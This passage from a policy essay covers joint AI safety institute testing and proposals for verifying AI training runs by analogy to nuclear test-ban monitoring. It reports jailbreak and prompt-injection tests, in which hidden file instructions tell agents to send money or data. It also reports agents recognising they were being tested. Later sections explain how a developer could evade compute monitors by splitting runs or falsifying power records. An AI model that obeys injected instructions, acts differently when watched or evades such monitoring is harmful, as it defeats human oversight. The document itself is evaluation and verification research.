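| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and Singapore and the United States had used the same examples. The teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted the model's final answer in different ways and allowed different amounts of text for its reasoning. Once they had corrected these differences, the share of answers that Singapore counted as wrong fell from 10.1 to 3.8 percent, so the test had caused most of the apparent mistakes.

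The gap on the reading test came from differences in method, not from an error. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. The American score therefore better reflects what the model can do when someone tries hard, and the British score better reflects what it does for a casual user. A law that applied to every model scoring above 80 would have covered this model based on the American score, but not the British or Singaporean one.

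### Ten languages and an unreliable judge

The second exercise, which ran until February 2025, tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore led these language tests, and institutes from seven other countries and the EU joined. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests. A separate strand dealt with cybersecurity.

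The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and *jailbreaks*, which are tricks to make a model ignore its rules. Singapore ran the prompts on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another language model then judged whether each answer was acceptable. People who knew the language checked these judgments and made the final decision.

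On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's were acceptable. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, and jailbreaks were the hardest prompts to resist. But each language had only one full run, few annotators and translations of uneven quality, so small differences between languages mean little.

The findings about the automatic judge are probably more useful. Its verdicts differed from the human ones in 18.9 percent of cases in Japanese and 15 percent in Telugu. In the counts that the Japanese institute published for one set of prompts, human annotators found 81 unacceptable answers among 400 from the first model, and the judge caught 41 of them. For the second model it caught 11 of 30. The judge never rejected an answer that the annotators accepted, so all its errors made the models look safer.

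Even these figures may overstate the judge's reliability, because the annotators could see its verdicts while they worked. Its most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. In a French test, the judge counted it as a success when a model that had to keep a password secret refused to reveal it but added that it was not "Delta012", which was the password.

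Annotators also disagreed with one another. The English annotator thought one answer about disabling copyright protection was too vague to be useful, while the French annotator thought a similar answer gave workable instructions. Canada's annotators, who handled the Cantonese prompts, pointed out that a question about T. S. Eliot's poems, meant to invite copyright infringement, was harmless in Canada because the copyright had expired there.

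Japan repeated the test in Japanese and English on its own systems, and Australia repeated it in Mandarin. In Japan's run, jailbreaks against one of the models worked 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English. Singapore's run also found weak defences in Japanese, with only about half the answers acceptable for at least one model. But Japan scored its run automatically, while Singapore used human annotators, so we cannot tell from these figures how closely the two institutes reproduced each other's measurements.

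### Testing agents

The network published its third joint testing exercise on 17 July 2025, when members met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States did not take part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two strands of the exercise, both about AI agents.

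Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents were given about 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. In the remaining tasks, the agent could cause harm through carelessness, for instance by publishing a list of messages that included a password. The email accounts, banks and websites were simulated.

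The larger model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average, and the smaller one 23 percent. These scores reflect more than safety, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or could not work the tools. In English, about 30 percent of the innocent tasks failed for these reasons. With 156 tasks, a score near 46 percent has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way from chance alone, which is enough to change the ranking of several languages.

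Two judge models scored the agents this time. Their judgments differed from people's in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Agents are harder to judge than chatbots because the judge has to follow a series of actions. One judge's output described an agent starting on a harmful task but still labelled the result an "outright refusal".

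Britain led the other strand, on cybersecurity. It worked with the EU's AI Office and Australia to test two models on 119 exercises in which an agent has to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. The three institutes began with identical settings and then changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Adding instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect. A higher *temperature*, the setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, lowered one model's performance but not the other's. Letting the models write twice as much text hardly helped.

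This differs from the pilot, where small changes in the scoring software and in how carefully the instructions were written had moved scores by several points, but the cybersecurity strand varied the instructions only slightly. Evaluators cannot easily tell in advance which details will matter, so they have to record all of them.

The participants also ran every exercise ten times. Of the 79 exercises in the easier set, one model solved 45 in some attempts but not in others, and the other model 39. For about half the exercises, a second attempt might therefore have reversed the result of the first. Five attempts reduced this uncertainty considerably, and ten reduced it only slightly more.

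Singapore and South Korea later ran a smaller joint test, described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). They gave agents 12 routine office and customer-service tasks with no attacker involved. Singapore AISI reports that agents could finish a task correctly and still mishandle the data, so a test that checks only task completion would miss the leak.

### Why a test is hard to repeat

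The network's members agree that other evaluators should be able to replicate a published result. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists this among the principles they settled on in San Diego in December 2025, along with reporting how uncertain a result is. The joint tests show that replication is difficult even for institutes that want to cooperate, because they have to match the instructions, tools, scoring and number of attempts, and then allow for chance.

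The institutes also need to test the same model. The pilot, the language tests and the cybersecurity strand all used models that institutes can download and keep, though two copies may still differ if one stores its numbers less precisely to save memory. A model that runs only on its developer's computers is harder to keep constant, because the company can update or withdraw it between one institute's test and the next.

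Agents can also notice that they are in a test. In the third exercise, one agent invented personal details for a fraudulent identity application and then advised the user to employ "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Annotators found at least two such cases for the larger model in English and five for the smaller one. In many of them, clumsy simulated tools revealed the test. An agent might also recognise a test without mentioning it, and these counts would miss that. If agents behave differently when they recognise a test, two institutes with equally unrealistic tests could get the same results and both be wrong about how an agent acts in real use.

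Secrecy is another obstacle. The Canadian institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold test questions about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons. Publishing those questions could help attackers, and developers might train models on them, which would spoil the test. This advice is sensible, but outsiders will find it hardest to check the results governments care about most.

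Few members have shown that they can check a result. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews each institute's documented role in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring framework. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any exercise, so the division is not simply between rich and poor countries. They could not tell whether either institute had wanted a larger role.

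This differs from the GSE's trials, in which countries contributed records from their own stations. Most of the AI exercises were more like a shared project, with the work divided among institutes, than a set of independent measurements. The pilot was the exception, and it produced the clearest evidence of disagreement between institutes. The IAEA routinely sends each sample to at least two laboratories, but the network has no similar practice. Adan and colleagues found no published exercise by the whole network after July 2025.

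### Who may test an unreleased model

An institute's warning is most useful before a company releases a dangerous model, but at that stage the company decides who may test it. Britain's AI Security Institute gets early access through voluntary agreements with the main developers, all of them foreign, but this arrangement proved fragile in September 2026.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the British institute test it first, although American bodies had been able to do so. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. His staff did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

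On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

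American officials wanted to be sure that the models were secure before foreign partners received them. One told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. It is unclear how the British tests of GPT-6 Astra fitted this policy, unless American testers had finished with that model first. It is also unclear whether the policy explains what happened with Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes it to the American request, but ITPro treats the two events separately, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

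The request was for a delay, but a delay of a few weeks can have the same effect as a permanent ban when a model is about to go on sale.

The US government dropped the restriction on 11 October, about three weeks after the new models came out. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, announced it the next day. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the institute was already testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan published no detailed terms and did not say whether American testers would still go first, how long the institute would have with each model, or what would happen if the US government reinstated the restriction. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence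 of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

Britain coordinates the network, has its best-funded institute and is a close American ally. If Britain can lose access to American models at Washington's request, Kenya and France have little reason to expect better treatment. Membership gives an institute no right to test models. Companies can refuse access, and some governments can press them to do so.

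Institutes could reduce the problem by sharing their results, as Adan and colleagues suggested in the 2024 IAPS commentary. Members without access to a model would then at least know what the others had found. But Adan and colleagues also noted that companies might be less willing to submit a model if several governments would see the results, and that governments might keep findings about cyberattacks to themselves. An institute that received only a summary would also have to take it on trust. In the pilot, Singapore's score changed by more than six points because of details that the teams found only by reading one another's code.

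## How monitoring AI differs from monitoring nuclear tests

An AI safety institute cannot test a model that its developer does not share, but other governments might still detect the training run. Detecting training runs would be closer to the GSE's seismic monitoring than testing models is. Under the US-China agreement that Daley imagines, each country would want to know about any large training run the other had not declared.

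### Signals, owners and background noise

No government can stop the seismic waves from a nuclear test at its border, but an AI training run sends out nothing comparable. Satellites and trade records may help outsiders find the data centre, but its power use shows only that the chips are busy. To learn what the chips are computing, outsiders need records that the operator holds. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adds that AI has no obvious equivalent of the IAEA's environmental sampling.

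Governments carried out the nuclear tests themselves, so a treaty directly bound those who might break it. Most AI developers are companies. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, report that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Under Daley's agreement, national laws would therefore require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat run jointly by both countries would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if it found a discrepancy. If a company broke the agreement, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether its government had quietly approved or did not know.

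Seismologists monitoring nuclear tests had to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, and governments rarely object to foreigners studying their earthquakes. An AI inspector has to distinguish a forbidden training run from other work on the same cluster, which may serve customers, scientists, the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Ruling out a forbidden run therefore requires learning something about all of these users' work, some of which may be confidential.

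AI monitoring does have one advantage over nuclear monitoring. Whereas a nuclear explosion is over before any instrument records it, a large training run takes weeks or months, so other governments could find out before it ends. They would need to do so in that time because a finished model can spread as fast as someone can copy it, while a country that has tested a bomb design still has to build an arsenal. Daley says that a system which detects the run only after the model is finished "provides information, not a warning".

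### A hidden training run in numbers

Suppose the agreement covers runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Assume also that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The rest is arithmetic:

- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.
- To finish in 100 days, the developer needs about 29,000 chips.
- Together these draw about 40 megawatts.

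A developer who wants to hide a training run could divide it among ten sites. If better algorithms then cut the necessary compute to a third, each site could be even smaller.

| | Chips at each site | Power at each site |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| Ten sites | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| Ten sites, a third of the compute | 960 | 1.35 MW |

The monitoring system's detection threshold would have to fall thirtyfold, from 40 megawatts to 1.35 megawatts, to detect the development of the same AI capability. A country hiding a nuclear test might reduce the explosion's signal by a similar factor by muffling it in a cavity.

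Splitting the run also has drawbacks. The sites have to exchange data constantly, which slows the training and leaves traces that monitors could detect. The monitors also have ten sites to find instead of one. If they have a 21 percent chance of finding each site, independently of the others, they have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. But finding one site would not prove a violation, because its share of the run is only 10²⁵ FLOP, which the agreement allows. The monitors would have to show that the site was part of a larger run.

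As algorithms improve, developers can train equally capable models with less compute. A run that needs only 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is legal, even if the resulting model has every capability the agreement was meant to warn about. The two governments could lower the limit, but they would then have to monitor many more harmless runs, much as a more sensitive seismic network picks up many more earthquakes.

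The developer can also use fewer chips over a longer run. With 58,000 chips, the run takes 50 days and draws about 80 megawatts. With 9,600 chips, it takes 300 days and draws about 13.5 megawatts. Using fewer chips makes a violation harder to see but gives other governments more time to notice it.

### How quickly a compute limit goes out of date

Researchers disagree about how fast algorithms are improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* distinguishes between measuring how much less compute a model needs to reach a given capability and measuring how much more capable a model becomes with the same compute. The first measure matters more for a compute limit.

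*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates the total efficiency gain in language models at about 3,360-fold. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a gain of 22,000-fold over a decade. If both figures cover ten years, efficiency improved about 2.3-fold a year on the lower estimate and 2.7-fold on the higher one. At those rates, the threefold saving in the example would take about 16 or 13 months, respectively. Over three years, the power needed for the 40-megawatt run would fall to about 3.5 megawatts on the lower estimate and 2 on the higher one, even if the run stayed at a single site and the chips did not improve.

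The gains behind these average rates depend heavily on scale, and for tiny runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP they might amount to only 20-fold over the decade. They were also uneven over time. The switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A limit that falls by a fixed percentage each year could therefore work well for several years and then become useless within months.

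Seismologists took years to learn how strongly waves travelled from the Soviet test site. Unlike AI systems, the rock there did not change after they measured it, so they could keep using the result.

Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, the largest runs could use roughly 3,000 times more compute by 2030. A government that fears being surprised by a rival's best model can therefore look for larger and larger runs, but one that fears any model above a certain level of ability, for instance in attacking computer networks, has to look for smaller and smaller ones. One fixed limit cannot serve both purposes for long. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it do more computation for each answer, which no limit on training would catch.

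### Enough access to verify, too much for safety

In the example, the monitors could narrow the uncertainty by looking inside more data centres, but that would also reveal more about those centres. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this the *transparency-security trade-off*. An agreement must give monitors enough access to prove that a state is complying, but the same access may show a rival how to defeat that state.

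They set it out as a bargaining model in which one state may arm in secret and another rewards it for not doing so. If the second state can only watch from outside, the deal holds when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

In one period, λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other state notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most that the deal can offer for compliance, G is the gain from successful arming compared with being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from exposure, which includes successful arming because that also becomes known. The right side is the expected profit from cheating. The full version also discounts future gains.

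With the invented values λ = 0.2, S = 10, G = 30 and *k* = 1, the deal holds as long as the other state would notice at least 37.5 percent of attempts to cheat. If G rises to 55, it would have to notice every attempt. So the more a state could gain by cheating, the better the monitoring has to be, and nobody knows how much a secret lead in AI would be worth. Daley accepts that a state which expected a lead to be large and lasting would have little reason to join his agreement.

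Inspections increase transparency, but they may also give the inspecting state more reason to attack or to restart the arms race. In some cases, no level of access would give the inspecting state enough information without exposing the inspected state to too much risk.

Coe and Vaynman find this in the disputes over Iraq after 1991. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at presidential palaces and the security office, which had hidden weapons work but also guarded Saddam Hussein. American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and Washington was helping Saddam's opponents, so he had good reason to keep inspectors out even with no weapons to hide. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons.

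Between the world wars, Britain likewise opposed inspecting land and air forces because inspections would have shown how weak its defences were. The naval powers did agree to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy to spy on.

The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles is a more encouraging case. The United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them itself. It later suggested inspecting only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

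But the sensor was only part of the reason for the agreement. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide incompetence. The missiles were no less secret than before, but the leaders' political judgement of the danger had changed. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic politics obstructs arms control only because the trade-off is usually severe. The Soviet change of mind suggests that politics also affects how severe the trade-off seems, which is closer to Gallagher's view.

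They expect the trade-off to be milder where states can see more from outside, where both societies are open, or where a trusted third party does the inspecting. The test-ban network benefits from outside visibility, because distant stations can record an explosion without anyone entering the country. An AI inspectorate would depend much more on states trusting it, and the infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows how easily a state might lose that trust.

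### Which technologies are hardest to inspect

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley applies to AI, use two variables to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from peaceful ones. If the uses are hard to tell apart, states need more monitoring. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If they use it widely, inspectors are likely to learn about much more than the weapons in the agreement.

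| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Missiles in silos: satellites can count them | Battleships: states relied on spies and the press |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: states accept inspectors | Biotechnology: no permanent inspectorate |

Daley's example from biotechnology is the fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The factory around it may also contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

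Military AI software is probably as hard to monitor as biotechnology, since the same model might plan a delivery route or an attack. Daley places large training clusters somewhere between biotechnology and missiles in silos. The clusters are big, stay in one place and depend on a few chip suppliers, but inspectors would find lawful and secret work on the same machines. An agreement to count chips would therefore be much easier to verify than one about what a model is for.

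### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley thinks better technology will only partly solve the problem of how states can verify more while intruding less, because the methods that detect cheating can also extract secrets from harmless data.

If each data centre reported the total chip-hours it spent on training every day, one report would reveal very little, but a year of reports might show when a laboratory starts its main runs and how often its equipment fails. An analyst who combined the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers might be able to predict the next model or work out how quickly the country could put its chips to military use. AI would make this analysis faster, and a rival could keep old reports and analyse them later with better systems.

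Daley describes how this could turn into a loop. The inspected state fears what its rival may learn, so it provides less data. The rival becomes less sure that the inspected state is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and makes the inspected state more fearful. A better monitoring system can speed this up, since it lets both honest inspectors and spies learn more.

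Daley supports this with arguments and historical parallels but no measurements, and the opposite happened at one point in the test-ban negotiations. When American seismologists lowered their estimate of how many Soviet earthquakes they might mistake for explosions, their government asked for fewer inspections. However, better analysis of earthquakes revealed few secrets, whereas computing records could reveal many. The loop is probably a danger mainly where the data contain much more than evidence of compliance.

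Daley's main remedy, *filterability*, is to separate that evidence from everything else. The inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, what they kept and whom they told, rather than rely on promises. The missile-factory sensor worked on a similar principle. Researchers have reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but Daley acknowledges that nobody has shown this would work for a whole agreement against a hostile government. No such safeguard can limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources, and Daley expects filterability only to slow the loop.

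### The argument over the nuclear analogy

Many critics have concluded from differences like these that nuclear arms control is the wrong model for AI. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a commentary for the British think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued that a bomb requires special materials, which inspectors can detect and governments can withhold. They thought AI would be difficult, if not impossible, to contain because it is mostly software with countless uses. They also wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence of an existential and catastrophic risk" from AI, and that fears of such a risk distracted from harms AI was already causing.

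Afina and Lewis's technical point still holds for finished models. Their point about evidence needs updating, because AI agents have since broken into real organisations' systems during testing. These break-ins are evidence that developers can lose control of their systems and that others can be harmed as a result, but they fall well short of showing that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Governments have also followed some of Afina and Lewis's advice. They wanted an international body inspired by the climate panel, and the UN now has a scientific panel on AI.

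Klyman and Piliero, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between civil and military use and AI has none. A country can run a power station without making bomb-grade uranium, but an AI system that helps chemists design medicines might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They somewhat exaggerate the contrast, since the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs. Their stronger argument is that once a developer has released a model openly, others can cheaply remove its safeguards, and no government can recall the copies.

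But they agree that governments can control compute, because few countries make the necessary chips. They estimate that the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. They also suggest adapting an American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea so that states would notify each other of dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs. The United States and China have since agreed to set up a channel for incidents. Daley, who uses the nuclear analogy, proposes something close to notification of training runs, so these critics of the analogy hold a similar position on monitoring.

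Baker is more optimistic, arguing that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying limits on large training runs would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Under a later treaty, inspectors counted warheads beneath soft covers that hid their design. The strongest nuclear verification systems also grew out of weaker ones, so an incomplete verification system for AI might be worth starting.

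However, the preparations include inventing secure, affordable ways to check how chips are used without exposing private data. Inventing them is most of the problem, so Baker has shown only that the rest would be manageable if someone succeeded. He did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, though he does not claim to speak for the company.

Hatz defends limited uses of the nuclear analogy, and some of the works she reviews compare chips with uranium because both are physical inputs that AI developers or bomb-makers need. But hidden chips are harder to find than hidden uranium because they are not radioactive, and a bomb has no equivalent of model weights, which anyone can copy.

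Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth, so it is not surprising that the authors she reviewed found uses for it. She also notes that nuclear history is a single example, and that we can't know how else it might have gone. She adds that AI is developing so quickly that the most relevant period of nuclear history may change before researchers finish studying it.

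## Proposals for a technical expert group on AI and what it would test

Much of the argument about monitoring AI concerns things nobody has measured, such as how large a training run a set of meters could miss, or how much a rival could learn about lawful work from the readings. Daley wants scientists to measure these jointly before governments commit to negotiating positions. Once a government has told its parliament that a monitoring system can or cannot be trusted, it has a reason to dispute contrary evidence.

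### An AI counterpart to the GSE

Daley's experiments would start from an agreed threat model, a written description of what a cheat is assumed to be able to do. Without one, a critic can answer every good result by imagining a more resourceful cheat, much as opponents of the test ban did with muffled explosions. Daley writes that some objections to an AI agreement will expose real faults, but others will be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". With an agreed threat model, critics would at least have to say which assumption they reject.

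He also asks for disclosed funding, independent replication and results with confidence intervals. The testers would measure both detection and *leakage*, which is anything the records reveal beyond whether a party complied. They would measure leakage by querying a system repeatedly and combining its answers with other information, as an intelligence agency would. A government that later demanded more access would have to base its demand on test results.

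Some of those results would help a party that wanted to cheat. Daley would give the sensitive work to a panel of people who have security clearances or whom both sides trust. The panel would publish its conclusions and their uncertainty but not its methods. This secrecy is probably unavoidable, but outsiders would have to trust the results without being able to check them. Daley accepts that the panel could not reassure anyone if the parties distrusted it.

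The group would work in short cycles and revise its methods after each one. The exercises could begin unofficially, or in parallel, with each country testing the same design at home. Parallel tests would not require access to a rival's chips, so they could start almost at once. However, the AI safety institutes' pilot test showed that small differences in software can easily make results hard to compare. Each country would also choose who played the cheat, and might choose someone who tried only obvious ways of cheating.

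Daley does not say who would appoint the experts, where they would meet or how long a cycle would last. He describes a way of working more than an institution, so the network of AI safety institutes, a UN body or a group of universities could in principle adopt it.

### Other proposals and the first test equipment

Daley appears to be the only one to name the GSE as a model for AI. Others who want rivals to develop verification together cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, for example, cites it in suggesting that a government building advanced AI could pool its verification research with other countries. The paper argues that every country gains if all of them adopt the same tools, so countries have less reason to compete over verification than over AI itself.

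Daley wants tests to begin before there is any limit to check. The 1988 experiment is a weaker precedent for this than the GSE, because it tested ways to check a limit that the two governments had already agreed on.

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter has more than 1,300 signatories, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. A group like the GSE would be one way to organise the international effort, and the research initiative on verification that Krawec proposes would be another.

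Two companies have started to build test equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot system for *recomputation*, in which a verifier repeats part of the declared work and checks whether the results match. The pilot uses a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and *network taps*, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. Matching the results is difficult because two computers can round numbers slightly differently while doing the same calculation.

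The other company, Lucid Computing, has fitted measuring equipment to servers in a research cluster so that a *red team*, a group that plays the attacker, can try to defeat the equipment. A government funds the red team, which controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This is closer to what Daley wants than a company testing its own product. But Amodo is a firm in the business, and its account is promotional and gives no results. Scientists from rival states do not appear to have run a joint trial of AI monitoring.

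### What the group could test

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the UN, sets out several methods that such a group could examine. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from Oxford, assesses which kinds of agreement these methods could support. Both focus on chips because they are physical objects that inspectors can count, and because a single Taiwanese company makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. At least four people who wrote the Oxford report, including Harack and Trager, took part in the expert discussion behind the UN brief, so the agreement between the two documents should carry less weight than if they were independent.

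For now, the expert group could test whether a computing cluster did what its owner declared, but not whether the resulting model was dangerous. The UN scientists think current techniques for examining a model's inner workings cannot prove anything to another party. Fujimoto and Benz write that these techniques do not yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept.

### Reports from cloud companies

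The simplest method uses the companies that rent out computing power. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the rental company would check for the notification before granting access to the chips. This would support the claim that a particular developer declared a particular run.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers the method already technically feasible. Providers have most of the necessary records because they need them for business. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists chip types, hours used, how the chips are connected, power draw and data traffic.

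It is less clear how far a rival should trust the reports. The UN scientists warn that self-reporting by developers cannot replace outside oversight, and that a developer could rent chips in a country outside the system. Some of the largest developers also own their data centres, so they would be checking on themselves. An expert group could test whether anyone can alter the records unnoticed, and whether a training run split among several providers would show up in their combined records.

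### Power and network meters

A verifier could use meters to check a provider's records without relying on the provider's honesty. The UN brief describes power meters and network monitors that technicians could add to existing hardware. These devices would send readings to the verifier and reveal any attempt to tamper with them. The readings would show how much energy the chips used and how much data they exchanged, but not what they calculated. They could support a claim that a cluster was idle for a month, or that its chips exchanged too little data to train a large model together.

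Power use is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because climate simulations and financial models can also draw a lot of power for a long time, as large training runs do. When *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* appeared in April 2026, no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

In October, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* how much hidden computing a power record would fail to rule out if the operator was trying to deceive the auditor. In the worst case, measured on Nvidia A100 chips, the amount was 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity, so the record on its own proved very little. It fell to about 6 percent under the tightest restrictions they considered, which let the auditor repeat the declared work and compare the power draw. Baker's earlier optimism depended on thorough preparation,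 and these results suggest that preparation has to include more than power meters.

Researchers are also trying finer measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines the electric current that feeds each chip and cites a public dataset with ten million measurements per second. Such detail might identify a workload more reliably than a building's electricity meter can, but it might also reveal more about the workload than the owner wants known. A trial would have to measure both how reliably it identifies workloads and how much else it reveals.

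Network monitoring is at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would capture the data entering and leaving a cluster, for later checks that both sides could trust. The design is schematic and leaves open how to decide whether the declared work was allowed.

Another possibility is to restrict the network as well as monitor it. With slow links between groups of chips, each group could still run a finished model, but training a large one across many groups would take too long. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers this relatively promising. It adds that researchers will have to do some of the verification work in sequence, so extra money later may not make up for a late start.

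### Chips that attest to their own work

In *attestation*, a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software it has loaded or the work it has done. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the statement came from that chip and that nobody has changed it. Attestation could support much more specific claims than a meter can, such as the claim that a training run used the agreed program or stayed below the agreed amount of computing.

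Some recent chips already offer a related feature called confidential computing. With it, a developer and a tester agree on a program, then the developer supplies a secret model and the tester supplies secret questions. Both learn only the score. The UN scientists doubt that this protection would withstand every attack a state could mount. Chips designed to attest to almost any property of a computation would take years to develop and install in enough of the world's data centres.

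Experts disagree more about verification built into hardware than about any of the other methods. According to the UN brief, the most optimistic think it could reach large-scale production in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic call it impossible. They may disagree partly because they have different opponents in mind. A company that wants to hide a training run has to get around the verification without ruining its business, while an intelligence agency can spend years taking chips apart in a laboratory.

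Each government would also have to believe that the chips contained no backdoors. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so the Chinese government would have good reason to worry. The UN scientists want auditors from several countries to examine the hardware and software. This work would suit an expert group, since neither government is likely to accept an audit by the other.

### A data centre that both sides have checked

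Harack and colleagues describe a system in which ordinary data centres would contain simple devices built only for verification. States would also create a *mutually verified data centre*, whose machines and software both sides had inspected. It could analyse confidential evidence from the other sites and release only an agreed answer, such as whether a training run had followed the rules. Each government would need complete confidence in this centre's computers, but much less in the millions of chips elsewhere.

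Nobody has built such a centre. Harack and colleagues think that rules for computing in data centres are unverifiable today but would become verifiable after five years of serious effort. They reached this conclusion under deliberately harsh assumptions:

- Developers can split large training runs among small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Algorithms may improve quickly.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
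- Future treaties may cover even that secret work.

This makes the forecast more credible, but it is still about equipment that doesn't exist. The report's forecasts for other subjects are less optimistic. After the same five years, states might be able to verify a system for detecting AI emergencies, but their ability to verify any rules on AI in weapons might be limited.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips until something better is ready, because they regard remote methods as immature. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, whose contributors did not all have to agree with everything in it. Inspectors could start work sooner than a mutually verified data centre could be ready, but they would also see more.

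None of these methods would find a data centre that a state had never declared. Governments would still need satellites, trade records, informants and their own intelligence agencies to find one.

### One trial, step by step

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) assessed verification methods for effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, speed of installation and cost. The assessments drew on existing research, 18 expert interviews and attempts to find weaknesses in the methods. A joint trial could replace some of these judgements with measurements. The trial below is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

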